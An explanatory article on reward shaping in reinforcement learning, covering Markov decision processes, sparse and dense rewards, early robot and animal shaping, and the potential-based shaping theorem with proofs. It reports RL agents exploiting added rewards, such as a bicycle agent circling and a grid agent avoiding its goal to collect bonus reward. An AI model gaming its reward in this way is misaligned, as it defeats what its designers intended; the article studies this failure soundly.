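# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning and the treatment of the reward signal as a secondary design choice

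## What a reward signal is and what it means to shape it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function, or reward signal. Using only these rewards, the agent has to learn which behavior earns the most reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train robots, game-playing programs and industrial controllers, and more recently to adjust large language models after their initial training.

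Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task so that the agent learns it faster. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, describes it as a technique inspired by animal training and says that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or loss in a game or profit in finance. But the natural reward can be very rare. In chess, a beginner makes many moves before winning or losing. Shaping adds rewards for progress, and the obvious choice in chess would be a small reward for each captured piece. However, an agent might then learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

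### The Markov decision process

Nearly all the theory of shaping assumes that the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Devidze (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists the parts:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition function $T$, where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R$;
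- a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1;
- a distribution from which the starting state comes.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state, given by $T$, depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The thesis writes the reward as $R(s,a)$, but $R(s,a,s')$ is more useful for shaping because progress depends on which state a step leads to.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

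$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Discounting makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the first step counts in full, and the same reward on the tenth step counts as $0.9^9$, about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. Other tasks come in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state such as the exit of a maze.

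The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and a star marks its value functions, $V^*$ and $Q^*$. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

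In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over all possible next states. The value of a state is the value of its best action, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. With finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without planning ahead by picking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

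A learning agent usually starts without knowing $T$ or $R$, so it can't just solve the equation. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table of guesses instead. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the guess $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation, with the observed outcome in place of the average:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

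The designer specifies the agent's goal through the reward. Devidze cites the reward hypothesis of reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Even if one doubts this as a philosophical claim, in practice a designer's wish affects which policy is optimal only if it affects the reward.

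### Sparse and dense rewards in a small maze

Take a maze with eleven open cells, a start S, a goal G and a wall (#) down the middle:

```
S # G
. # .
. # .
. # .
. . .
```

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The shortest route takes ten moves: four down, two right and four up. Suppose the step into G brings a reward of 1, every other step brings 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. This reward is sparse, which usually means that the reward function equals zero for most states and actions (*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, 2023).

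The correct values are easy to calculate. The cell just before G has value 1, the one before that 0.9, and so on back to about 0.39 at the start. But a new agent's table is all zeros, so all four moves look equally good in every cell and it picks at random. At least half its moves run into walls, and the rest take it back as often as forward. On average it needs 220 moves to reach G for the first time, and it would need 840 if the passage were twice as long.

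Even after the agent reaches G, it learns slowly. The first success changes only one entry in the Q-learning table, the one for the last move, because every earlier move led to a cell whose guesses were still zero. If the agent then walked straight to the goal in each later episode, the effect of the reward would spread back one cell per episode, and the start cell's guesses would first change in the tenth. Devidze notes that an agent that receives no reward signal has nothing to learn from and keeps acting at random, and that when a reward does come at the end of a long sequence, it is hard to tell which actions earned it.

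A designer could add a reward of 0.1 for each step along the passage towards G and −0.1 for each step back. This is a dense reward, one that gives feedback at most steps. Only "down" leads out of the start cell, so a random agent now gets its first useful signal after four moves on average, rather than 220. The table's value for "down" then immediately rises above those of the other three moves.

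Density alone doesn't explain the gain, though. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) studied tasks of this kind, where an agent with no prior information has to find a goal. Earlier work had concluded that the time needed grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem unless one augments the learning method. Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change in the reward, a penalty for every action, is enough to make the problem tractable. In the maze, the penalty is −1 per move. It carries no information about where G is, but it works because the agent's guesses start at zero. The guess for any move the agent has tried drops below the guesses for moves it hasn't, so the agent keeps trying new ones. They proved that changing the starting values instead, with the reward left as it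 was, also makes the problem tractable.

A dense reward can also discourage correct moves. S and G are two cells apart in a straight line, with the wall between them. Each of the first four correct moves increases the agent's straight-line distance to G, so a reward for reducing that distance would penalize all four.

### Task reward, shaping reward and learned reward

People use "reward design" for several kinds of work, and arguments about it often go wrong because the speakers have different ones in mind.

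Specifying the task reward means deciding what counts as success. Devidze retells a textbook example of a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish, which could therefore make more rubbish to collect. The mistake is in the goal itself. The robot would be scoring very well on its reward function, so speeding up training would not help.

A designer who adds a shaping reward treats the task reward as correct and supplements it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the agent trains on $R + F$, where $R$ is the task reward and $F$ is the shaping reward, but its performance is still judged on $R$ alone. $F$ is only an aid to training, so a designer who could get the same agent in the same time without it would lose nothing by leaving it out.

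When nobody can write $R$ down, as with the helpfulness of an answer to a question, developers can learn a reward from human data. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the model's score serves as the reward. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would make an expert's behaviour optimal. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour (one that gives the same reward for everything fits any behaviour), so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them.

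Bahrpeyma's survey classes a learned reward as a replacement for $R$ and uses "shaping" only for rewards added to $R$. It has separate categories for methods that redistribute or relabel the task reward and for methods that leave it unchanged and act on the policy, the gradient or the choice of training tasks. The distinction matters because the standard guarantees about shaping apply directly only to addition. A single system can still combine a learned reward with shaping. A reward model trained on human comparisons often gives one score for a whole response, which provides about as little information about each step as the single reward at the end of the maze, so a developer might well add a shaping reward.

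Adding to a reward function and replacing it can't be distinguished algebraically. Devidze describes reward design as substituting a new reward function $\hat R$ for the original $\bar R$, but any such substitution is also an addition, with $F = \hat R - \bar R$. The difference is whether the original is still used to evaluate the finished agent. If it is, the new function is a training aid; otherwise, it has become the task.

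### What a shaping reward has to achieve

Policy invariance means that a task has the same set of optimal policies with and without the shaping reward. For many purposes, it is enough that every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, but it is easy to design a shaping reward that violates even this weaker condition.

Suppose the agent in the maze still receives 0.1 for each step towards G but no longer loses 0.1 for each step back. When it is one step from the goal, it can finish and collect 1.1, or it can step back and forward forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this pacing is worth about 0.47, so finishing is still best. With $\gamma = 0.99$, pacing is worth about 4.97 because later rewards count for more, and the optimal policy never enters the goal. Restoring the penalty of 0.1 for each step back makes pacing worth slightly less than zero. Ng, Harada and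 Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved the general result behind this fix, which is that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it equals the discounted "potential" of the state a step leads to minus the potential of the state it leaves.

Devidze uses "informativeness" to mean how well a reward function speeds the agent towards the desired behaviour, and concedes that it is difficult to quantify. To test whether shaping makes learning faster, experimenters typically plot performance on the task reward against the amount of training and compare the curves. They can't use the shaped reward $R + F$ for the comparison, because an agent could score well on that sum by collecting $F$.

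A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged does not necessarily speed up learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agents could see only a small patch around themselves. Some received a potential-based reward computed from the length of the shortest path to the goal, and they learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. Others received a reward that used the same formula with straight-line distance, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. The experiment detected no increase in their learning speed, and more than twice as many of them died in the lava early in training. Agents that received a bonus for progress with no penalty for retreat, like the one in the maze, did worst, and none learned the task in 20 runs.

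According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), how much an agent gains from this kind of shaping also depends on its initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards. The paper reports that adding a constant to the potential can increase the gain without changing which states the potential favours. The same shaping reward $F$ can therefore speed up one learner and do little for another.

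Bahrpeyma also claims that researchers have worked hard to improve how an agent learns, through better exploration, planning and representation, but have paid comparatively less attention to the information that reaches the learner, often leaving the task reward fixed. Published research can support or contradict this claim.

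## Before 1999: from animal training to robot learning

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed shaping as a way to train animals, decades before computer scientists borrowed the word. A pigeon may never peck a particular spot in its cage on its own, so a trainer who waits for a peck before giving food could wait forever. Skinner first fed the bird whenever it turned slightly towards the spot, from any part of the cage. Once the bird did this often, he withheld food until it also moved a little towards the spot. He then fed it only when it came closer and closer, then only when it moved its head forward, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. Psychologists call this reinforcing successive approximations.

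Withholding food matters as much as giving it. When a behavior stops earning food, the animal starts trying variations, and the trainer rewards one that is closer to the target.

Skinner's only reward was food, and he changed what the pigeon had to do to get it. In the notation of reward functions, the pigeon learns under a sequence $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$, in which $R_n$ gives food only for the peck. Machine learning kept the term "shaping" but changed the procedure, adding a shaping reward $F$ to the task's own reward $R$. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a paper on a simulated two-legged walker, earlier shaping rewards had been static, meaning that they did not change with the learner's experience. A machine learner with static shaping trains on the same sum $R + F$ throughout.

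By the last stage of Skinner's procedure, the bird gets no reward for turning towards the spot, so it has no reason to keep turning back and forth. A static $F$ still rewards at the end of training whatever it rewarded at the start. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe Skinner's idea as rewarding all behaviour that leads to the desired behaviour, and give the example of a rat rewarded for any movement towards a lever. This describes the early stages fairly but leaves out the withdrawal of the early rewards. However, withdrawing them takes a trainer who watches the animal and judges when to raise the standard, whereas a programmer can write a static $F$ once and leave it running.

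### Robots that earned rewards along the way

In 1992, Gullapalli and Barto applied shaping to a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) cites this work for the idea of adding extra rewards to a delayed one so that the robot learns faster. The task resembles that of Skinner's rat, and the reward is just as sparse if the robot receives it only for pressing a key.

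Maja Mataric's 1994 foraging robots, which had to collect pucks and bring them home, faced a harder problem because four of them shared the same space. Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, describes how she simplified the task. She programmed grasping and dropping by hand, and each robot only had to learn when to use five ready-made behaviours: avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting. It chose based on whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether an intruder was near and whether it was night. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 situations and only 80 pairs of situation and behaviour, which Mataric thought the robots should, in theory, learn easily. In practice, they couldn't try the pairs quickly or evenly because their sensors were noisy and the other robots kept changing the situation.

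Mataric rewarded her robots for more than delivering a puck. Each robot had several goals, and she rewarded each goal separately. She also added "progress estimators", functions that gave positive or negative reinforcement according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. She expected them to reduce the damage that occasional errors did to learning, encourage exploration, and reduce "thrashing", or aimless switching between behaviours. She also expected that robots would be less likely to get credit for an inappropriate behaviour that happened to end in success.

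Mataric compared three versions by the percentage of the correct policy that the robots learned, averaged over twenty trials: the full scheme, the separate goals without progress estimators, and ordinary Q-learning with a reward only when a robot dropped a puck at home. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the progress estimators also helped to decide when a robot should switch behaviours, and removing them may have changed more than the feedback. Mataric concluded that separate goals and progress estimators make learning possible in complex, changing worlds and accelerate it "in any domain". That is a broad conclusion to draw from foraging and a second task in which two robots pushed a box.

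Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti stayed closer to the psychology. In *Robot Shaping* (1994), they used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour they had defined beforehand. One such robot, the AutonoMouse, learned to approach a light, even with noise and "lesions" added to make the task harder. In *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, Dorigo wrote that training guided the system while it learned and so reduced the number of cycles it needed.

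By 1998 the two had explained what the trainer's reward represented, in *Incremental Robot Shaping*, written with Urzelai and Floreano in Lausanne. The paper calls the software that hands out rewards the reinforcement program and treats it as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, which learning translates into a working controller. This reward is therefore the task reward itself, not an $F$ that helps the robot towards some other $R$, and it can be checked only against what the engineer wanted.

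If a trained robot misbehaves, either it has not learned what its trainers taught it, or it has learned correctly and they taught it the wrong thing. Urzelai and colleagues wanted engineers to test for these two problems separately. The distinction mattered in their own system because the reinforcement program that trained each module of the controller also rated the module's performance. Learning switched on whenever the rating fell below a threshold, such as 90% positive signals. A module with a mistaken program could therefore receive an excellent rating, and no further learning would correct it.

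None of these researchers took the reward as given. Mataric's short paper has a section on designing reward functions, where she complains that reinforcement learning methods hide the designer's knowledge in the reward, often in an ad hoc way. Her complaint is some evidence that the field at large was careless about rewards, but it is one roboticist's opinion, and a handful of robot projects can't show how other researchers treated rewards.

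### The bicycle

The best-known failure of the period appears in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Riding to the goal is difficult because the agent must steer toward it while keeping its balance. They trained the agent with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each update back over recent steps.

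Randløv later described the balancing task in more detail in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent senses the angle of the handlebars and how fast it is changing, as well as the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The reward is −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 otherwise, regardless of where the bicycle goes. To succeed, the agent has to stay up for 1,000 seconds, in which time it rides 2.8 km.

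To get the agent to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. In a passage that Toryn Klassen quoted in a 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

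A rider on a circle approaches a distant goal for half of each lap and moves away from it for the other half. The agent collects reward during the first half and receives no penalty during the second. At the speed in Randløv's balancing task, 2.8 metres per second, a lap takes about 45 seconds on the smallest of these circles and about 112 on the largest. A bicycle can't reverse, so circling is the natural way for it to do what the agent in the maze did by stepping back and forth.

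Making the goal more valuable does not always fix this. Klassen's lecture includes a simplified version of the problem in which it fails. The bicycle has four positions in a row and then the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each forward step except the one into the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again adds 1 to the total. Riding straight from the first position to the goal gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Riding there after one detour gives 107, and after two detours 108. Even if the goal were worth a million, one more detour would still increase the total. With discounting, a large enough reward at the goal does make the direct route best, but the designer has to know how large is enough.

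Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the failure in a setting simple enough to measure. Their agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and received a reward for reaching the opposite corner. The experimenters also added 1 whenever it chose "right" or "down", the two directions that lead to the goal. "Left" and "up" earned 0. With their discount factor of 0.99, alternating between right and left forever earns a discounted total of about 50, while a direct trip earns a little over 30 in added rewards before they stop at the goal.

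They ran this 50 times for 100 episodes each. The agent with the added reward got worse as training went on, because it gradually learned that it could earn more reward by not reaching its destination. In the terms that Urzelai and colleagues used, the agent had correctly learned the wrong thing from its trainers.

Animal trainers had seen a different kind of failure. Two of Skinner's students, Marian and Keller Breland, used food to train a pig to put a coin in a piggy bank, but the pig began rooting the coin into the ground instead. It was treating the coin like food, even though it got no food for doing so. The bicycle agent had no such instincts to interfere, and did exactly what brought it reward.

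After a first attempt in which the agent rode in circles, Randløv and Alstrøm taught it to ride the bicycle to its goal. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, the pair proposed a hierarchy of reward signals to keep the extra reinforcement separate from the basic task.

### Soccer and small rewards

Soccer has the same problem. If a player gets a small reward for every touch of the ball, with no limit on touches, the player may collect the most reward by standing next to the ball and tapping it for the whole match.

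*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a simulated team whose scoring guards against this. Andre and Teller built the team for the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. They used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and mutating the more successful ones. Genetic programming is not reinforcement learning, but it has the same difficulty with rare successes. A beginner team never scores a goal, so counting only goals can't distinguish one bad team from another.

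Andre and Teller gave credit for simpler achievements and ranked them. Getting near the ball was worth thousandths of a point, kicking it hundredths, and keeping it out of one's own half tenths. A goal was worth a whole point, and the gap between winning and losing was 30 points. They intended each item to outweigh everything below it, so that once a team could score, the small credits would hardly matter. They also capped the credit for kicking so that a team could not keep adding to it by kicking more often.

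Andre and Teller also used a method closer to Skinner's. Each team first played on an empty field, then against players that stood still and kicked the ball when it came near, and then against the 1997 champions. Teams that did badly at one stage did not go on to the next. Darwin United finished in the middle of the competition's rankings, with a win, a loss and a draw, which is respectable for a team that had to evolve most of its play. It is unclear how much of this was due to the scoring, since Andre and Teller also gave the first generation some simple routines for running to the ball and kicking it.

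Their ranking doesn't carry over easily to reinforcement learning. It works because each item adds a limited amount to the score for a whole game. A reinforcement learning agent collects rewards step by step, and small ones add up. If a touch earns 0.01 and a goal earns 1, a hundred touches earn as much as a goal when there is no discounting.

### Harmless or not?

The obvious fix for the bicycle is to penalize driving away from the goal, and Mataric's progress estimators already gave negative reinforcement as well as positive. But the size of the penalty matters. If it is too small, the agent still gains reward by riding in circles. If it is much larger than the reward for approaching, the agent loses more reward on a detour than it can regain, which is a problem in a place like the maze, where a detour is the only route.

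An added reward that an agent can collect by going round in circles does not always do visible damage. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried one on the cart-pole task, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They added 0.1 for each push towards the side on which the pole was leaning. This did much less harm than the reward in the grid, because the aim in cart-pole is to keep going for as long as possible, and an agent that keeps repeating a rewarded loop does that. The added reward still changed which policy was best, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would receive none of it.

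In 1998, a designer could not tell from the added reward alone whether it was safe. That depended on the task, the discount factor and what else the agent could earn, and no general rule covered all three until Ng, Harada and Russell proved one the following year. Until then, designers had to train the agent and watch what it did. A problem could take a long time to appear, since an agent may head for the goal in its early episodes and only later learn that it earns more by staying away.

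## 1999: the theorem on potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a rule that lets a designer check an added reward before training any agent. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds any change in that number to the agent's reward. An agent that moves from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 6 gains 3, and loses 3 if it goes back. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping came from added rewards that did not have this form.

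Klassen's simplified bicycle task shows the difference. Each step earns −1, the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The bonus of 3 for each step to the right rewarded looping, because every round trip added 1 to the total. In the lecture, Klassen replaces the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the row of four positions and 9 for the goal. A step right still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step left now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip earns −2, as it did before shaping.

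| Route from the first position | Task reward alone | With the bonus | With the potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Two round trips on the way | 93 | 108 | 102 |

The totals in the last column are all 9 higher than the task reward alone. That 9 is the potential of the goal minus the potential of the starting position, and the agent can't change it by taking a different route.

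### The statement and its assumptions

Take a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. A shaping reward $F(s,a,s')$ is potential-based if some function $\Phi$ gives each state a real number such that, for every transition,

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine-learning models, restates in an appendix:

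- Sufficiency: if $F$ is potential-based, every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. The reverse holds too, so the two tasks have the same optimal policies.
- Necessity: if $F$ is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it.

The first half of the theorem doesn't require $\Phi$ to be good. A designer could assign it random values without changing the optimal policies, although learning might take much longer. The designer also doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the task reward. However, if the task reward $R$ makes the wrong behavior optimal, that behavior remains optimal after potential-based shaping.

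Without discounting, total reward might be infinite, so the theorem needs two further conditions. There must be a final state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state. The row of positions breaks the second condition, since a bicycle could go back and forth forever. This violation does no harm here because that policy loses 2 on every round trip, with or without the potentials.

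The first half was not entirely new. In his course notes *Reward Shaping*, Aditya Mahajan credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method". He credits Ng, Harada and Russell with re-establishing it and adding a partial converse, the necessity half.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

The first proof of sufficiency starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the original task and subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides:

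$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr] - \Phi(s)$$

Now add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the square brackets and subtract it again, which changes nothing. The subtracted copy can move inside the maximum, because $\Phi(s')$ is the same whichever action $a'$ the agent takes next. The $\Phi(s)$ at the end can move inside the brackets, because the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

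$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

The two terms after $R$ are the shaping reward $F$. Writing $\hat Q(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ turns the equation into

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the task with reward $R + F$. With $\gamma$ below 1 it has only one solution, so $\hat Q$ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. With a prime marking the shaped task,

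$$Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential, so the best action does not change. If three actions are worth 5, 7 and 4 in a state with potential 6, they are worth −1, 1 and −2 after shaping.

### Proof by adding up the rewards

The second proof follows one run of the agent through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, and adds up the discounted shaping rewards. The first three are

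$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\bigr]$$

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

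If the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. Shaping then adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so it can't change this amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the term "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to move an object through a conservative force field, such as gravity, depends only on where the object starts and ends, not on the path between them.

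If an episode does end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can depend on the final state, so designers usually give terminal states a potential of zero. A time limit can also leave this term nonzero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stopped their episodes after 324 steps and used a discount factor of 0.99, so the term was at most $0.99^{324}$, or about 4%, of the largest potential.

Bahrpeyma points out that, with discounting, every step around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose two neighbouring states both have potential −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each step between them earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Unlike the reward that sent the bicycle in circles, this gives the agent no reason to loop, because from either state it will collect a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards over the rest of its run, whatever it does. One round trip earns 1.9 and delays the later shaping rewards by two steps,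 which reduces their value from 10 to 8.1, so the total is still 10.

The $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to overlook. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, remarks that people sometimes leave it out. Rearranging an identity that Khabibullaev and Dandekar use in their proofs shows what happens then:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

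The simpler formula, which omits $\gamma$, equals the correct one plus an extra reward for every state the agent enters, in proportion to that state's potential. This extra reward can keep an agent from finishing. Suppose the agent is next to a goal worth 1, in a state with potential 2, and can stay there by bumping into a wall. The goal has potential 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without $\gamma$ in the formula, entering the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1 and staying earns 0, so the agent does best by never finishing. With $\gamma$, each bump earns −0.2, for a discounted total of −2 over an endless run. Finishing still earns −1, so it is better by 1, as in the original task.

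### Policies that are nearly optimal

A trained agent rarely has a perfectly optimal policy, so a guarantee about optimal policies alone would be of limited use. Fortunately, the same identity holds for any policy $\pi$:

$$Q'^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V'^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

The proof is the Bellman argument with the maximum over next actions replaced by the value of the action $\pi$ takes, or by an average if $\pi$ chooses at random. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Mahajan's notes prove the identity by working backwards. It holds at the last step by construction. If it holds at one step, the potentials of the next state cancel in the equation for the step before, so it holds there too.

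Subtracting the identity for $\pi$ from the one for an optimal policy removes $\Phi$ altogether:

$$V'^*(s) - V'^\pi(s) = V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$$

A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return on the shaped task therefore also falls 0.05 short on the original one. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences in return between them.

An added reward can preserve the optimal policy and still fail this stricter test. In the earlier maze, with a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards G and no penalty for a step back, suppose $\gamma$ is now 0.955. From the cell next to G, finishing earns 1.1 and pacing back and forth forever earns about 1.09, so finishing is still optimal. But an agent that paces loses only about 1% of the shaped return while earning no task reward. Jenner and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the added reward preserves the optimal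 policies for every task reward and all the transition probabilities the designer allows for. Such a reward also preserves the ranking of all the other policies.

### Choosing the potential

The identity also suggests using $V^*(s)$, the optimal value of each state in the original task, as the potential $\Phi(s)$. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then zero.

Take three states in a row before a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Their optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the goal itself has potential 0 because nothing happens after it. With these values as potentials, the agent receives:

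- from the first state to the second: 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0
- from the second state to the third: 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- from the third state into the goal: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- from the second state back to the first: 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171

Every correct step earns 0 and the step back brings an immediate loss. Its size is exactly what the mistake costs in the original task, where the agent would otherwise have had 0.9 and now has 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The agent no longer has to wait for news of the goal to spread back through its table one state at a time. It can compare the rewards of its next possible moves and ignore everything after them. (When outcomes are random, it has to compare averages.)

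Parr makes the same point about value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of state values when the transition probabilities are known. The table normally starts at zero. If $\Phi = V^*$, the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is zero, so the method converges in one iteration.

A designer who knew $V^*$ would have little left to learn, so in practice the advice is to guess it. By the theorem, a bad guess can't change which policy is best, but Parr warns that a terrible potential can still slow convergence and make the agent waste its exploration. For the cart-pole task, Parr suggests using minus the angle between the pole and the vertical as the potential. The agent is then penalized as soon as the pole tips, well before it falls. Unlike the bonus for pushing towards the lean that Harutyunyan and colleagues tried, this potential doesn't make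 an upright pole less attractive to the agent.

Two potentials can have the same differences between states and still give an agent different rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar consider adding a constant $c$ to the potential of every non-terminal state. Each ordinary step then earns $(1-\gamma)c$ less, and the last step earns $c$ less. In the row of three states, subtracting 1 from each non-terminal potential makes the two ordinary correct steps earn 0.1 each and the step into the goal earn 1. The step back now earns −0.071. The discounted total for the direct route is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1, which is 1 more than before. Any other route gains the same amount, so the optimal policy can't change, but a learner that starts with a table of zeros now gets rewards for correct moves that used to earn none. Without discounting, adding a constant to every potential, including the goal's, has no effect,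 which is why Klassen could give the goal a potential of 9 in the bicycle example.

### Why other forms are not always safe

Parr uses loops to introduce the necessity half of the theorem. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop must add up to zero; otherwise an agent could gain by going around in one direction or lose by being forced to. The bonus for moving right fails this test because a potential for it would have to rise by 3 on the step right and stay the same on the step back.

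For $\gamma$ below 1, a short proof covers every case. Given an $F$ that is not potential-based, it constructs a world where the agent can choose between two courses of action that collect different totals of $F$.

If $F$ assigns different rewards to two actions that take the agent from the same state to the same next state, the construction is easy. It makes both actions always lead to that next state, so the agent can choose the larger or the smaller reward.

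Otherwise $F$ depends only on the two states, as $F(s,s')$. Let $z be any state, and suppose the agent stays there forever once it arrives. Let $D(s)$ be the discounted total of $F$ that the agent collects by going directly from $s$ to $z$ and staying. If it goes through $s'$ first, it collects $F(s,s') + \gamma D(s')$. If the two totals were equal for every pair of states, then $F(s,s')$ would equal $D(s) - \gamma D(s')$, which is the potential-based form with $\Phi = -D$ and contradicts the starting assumption. So the totals differ for at least one pair, and the agent can have a choice between the direct route and the detour.

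Now let the task reward be $R = -F/2$. In the original task, the agent does best by collecting as little $F$ as possible. In the shaped task, the reward is $R + F = F/2$, so the agent does best by collecting as much $F$ as possible. No policy does both, so every policy that is optimal in the shaped task is suboptimal in the original task.

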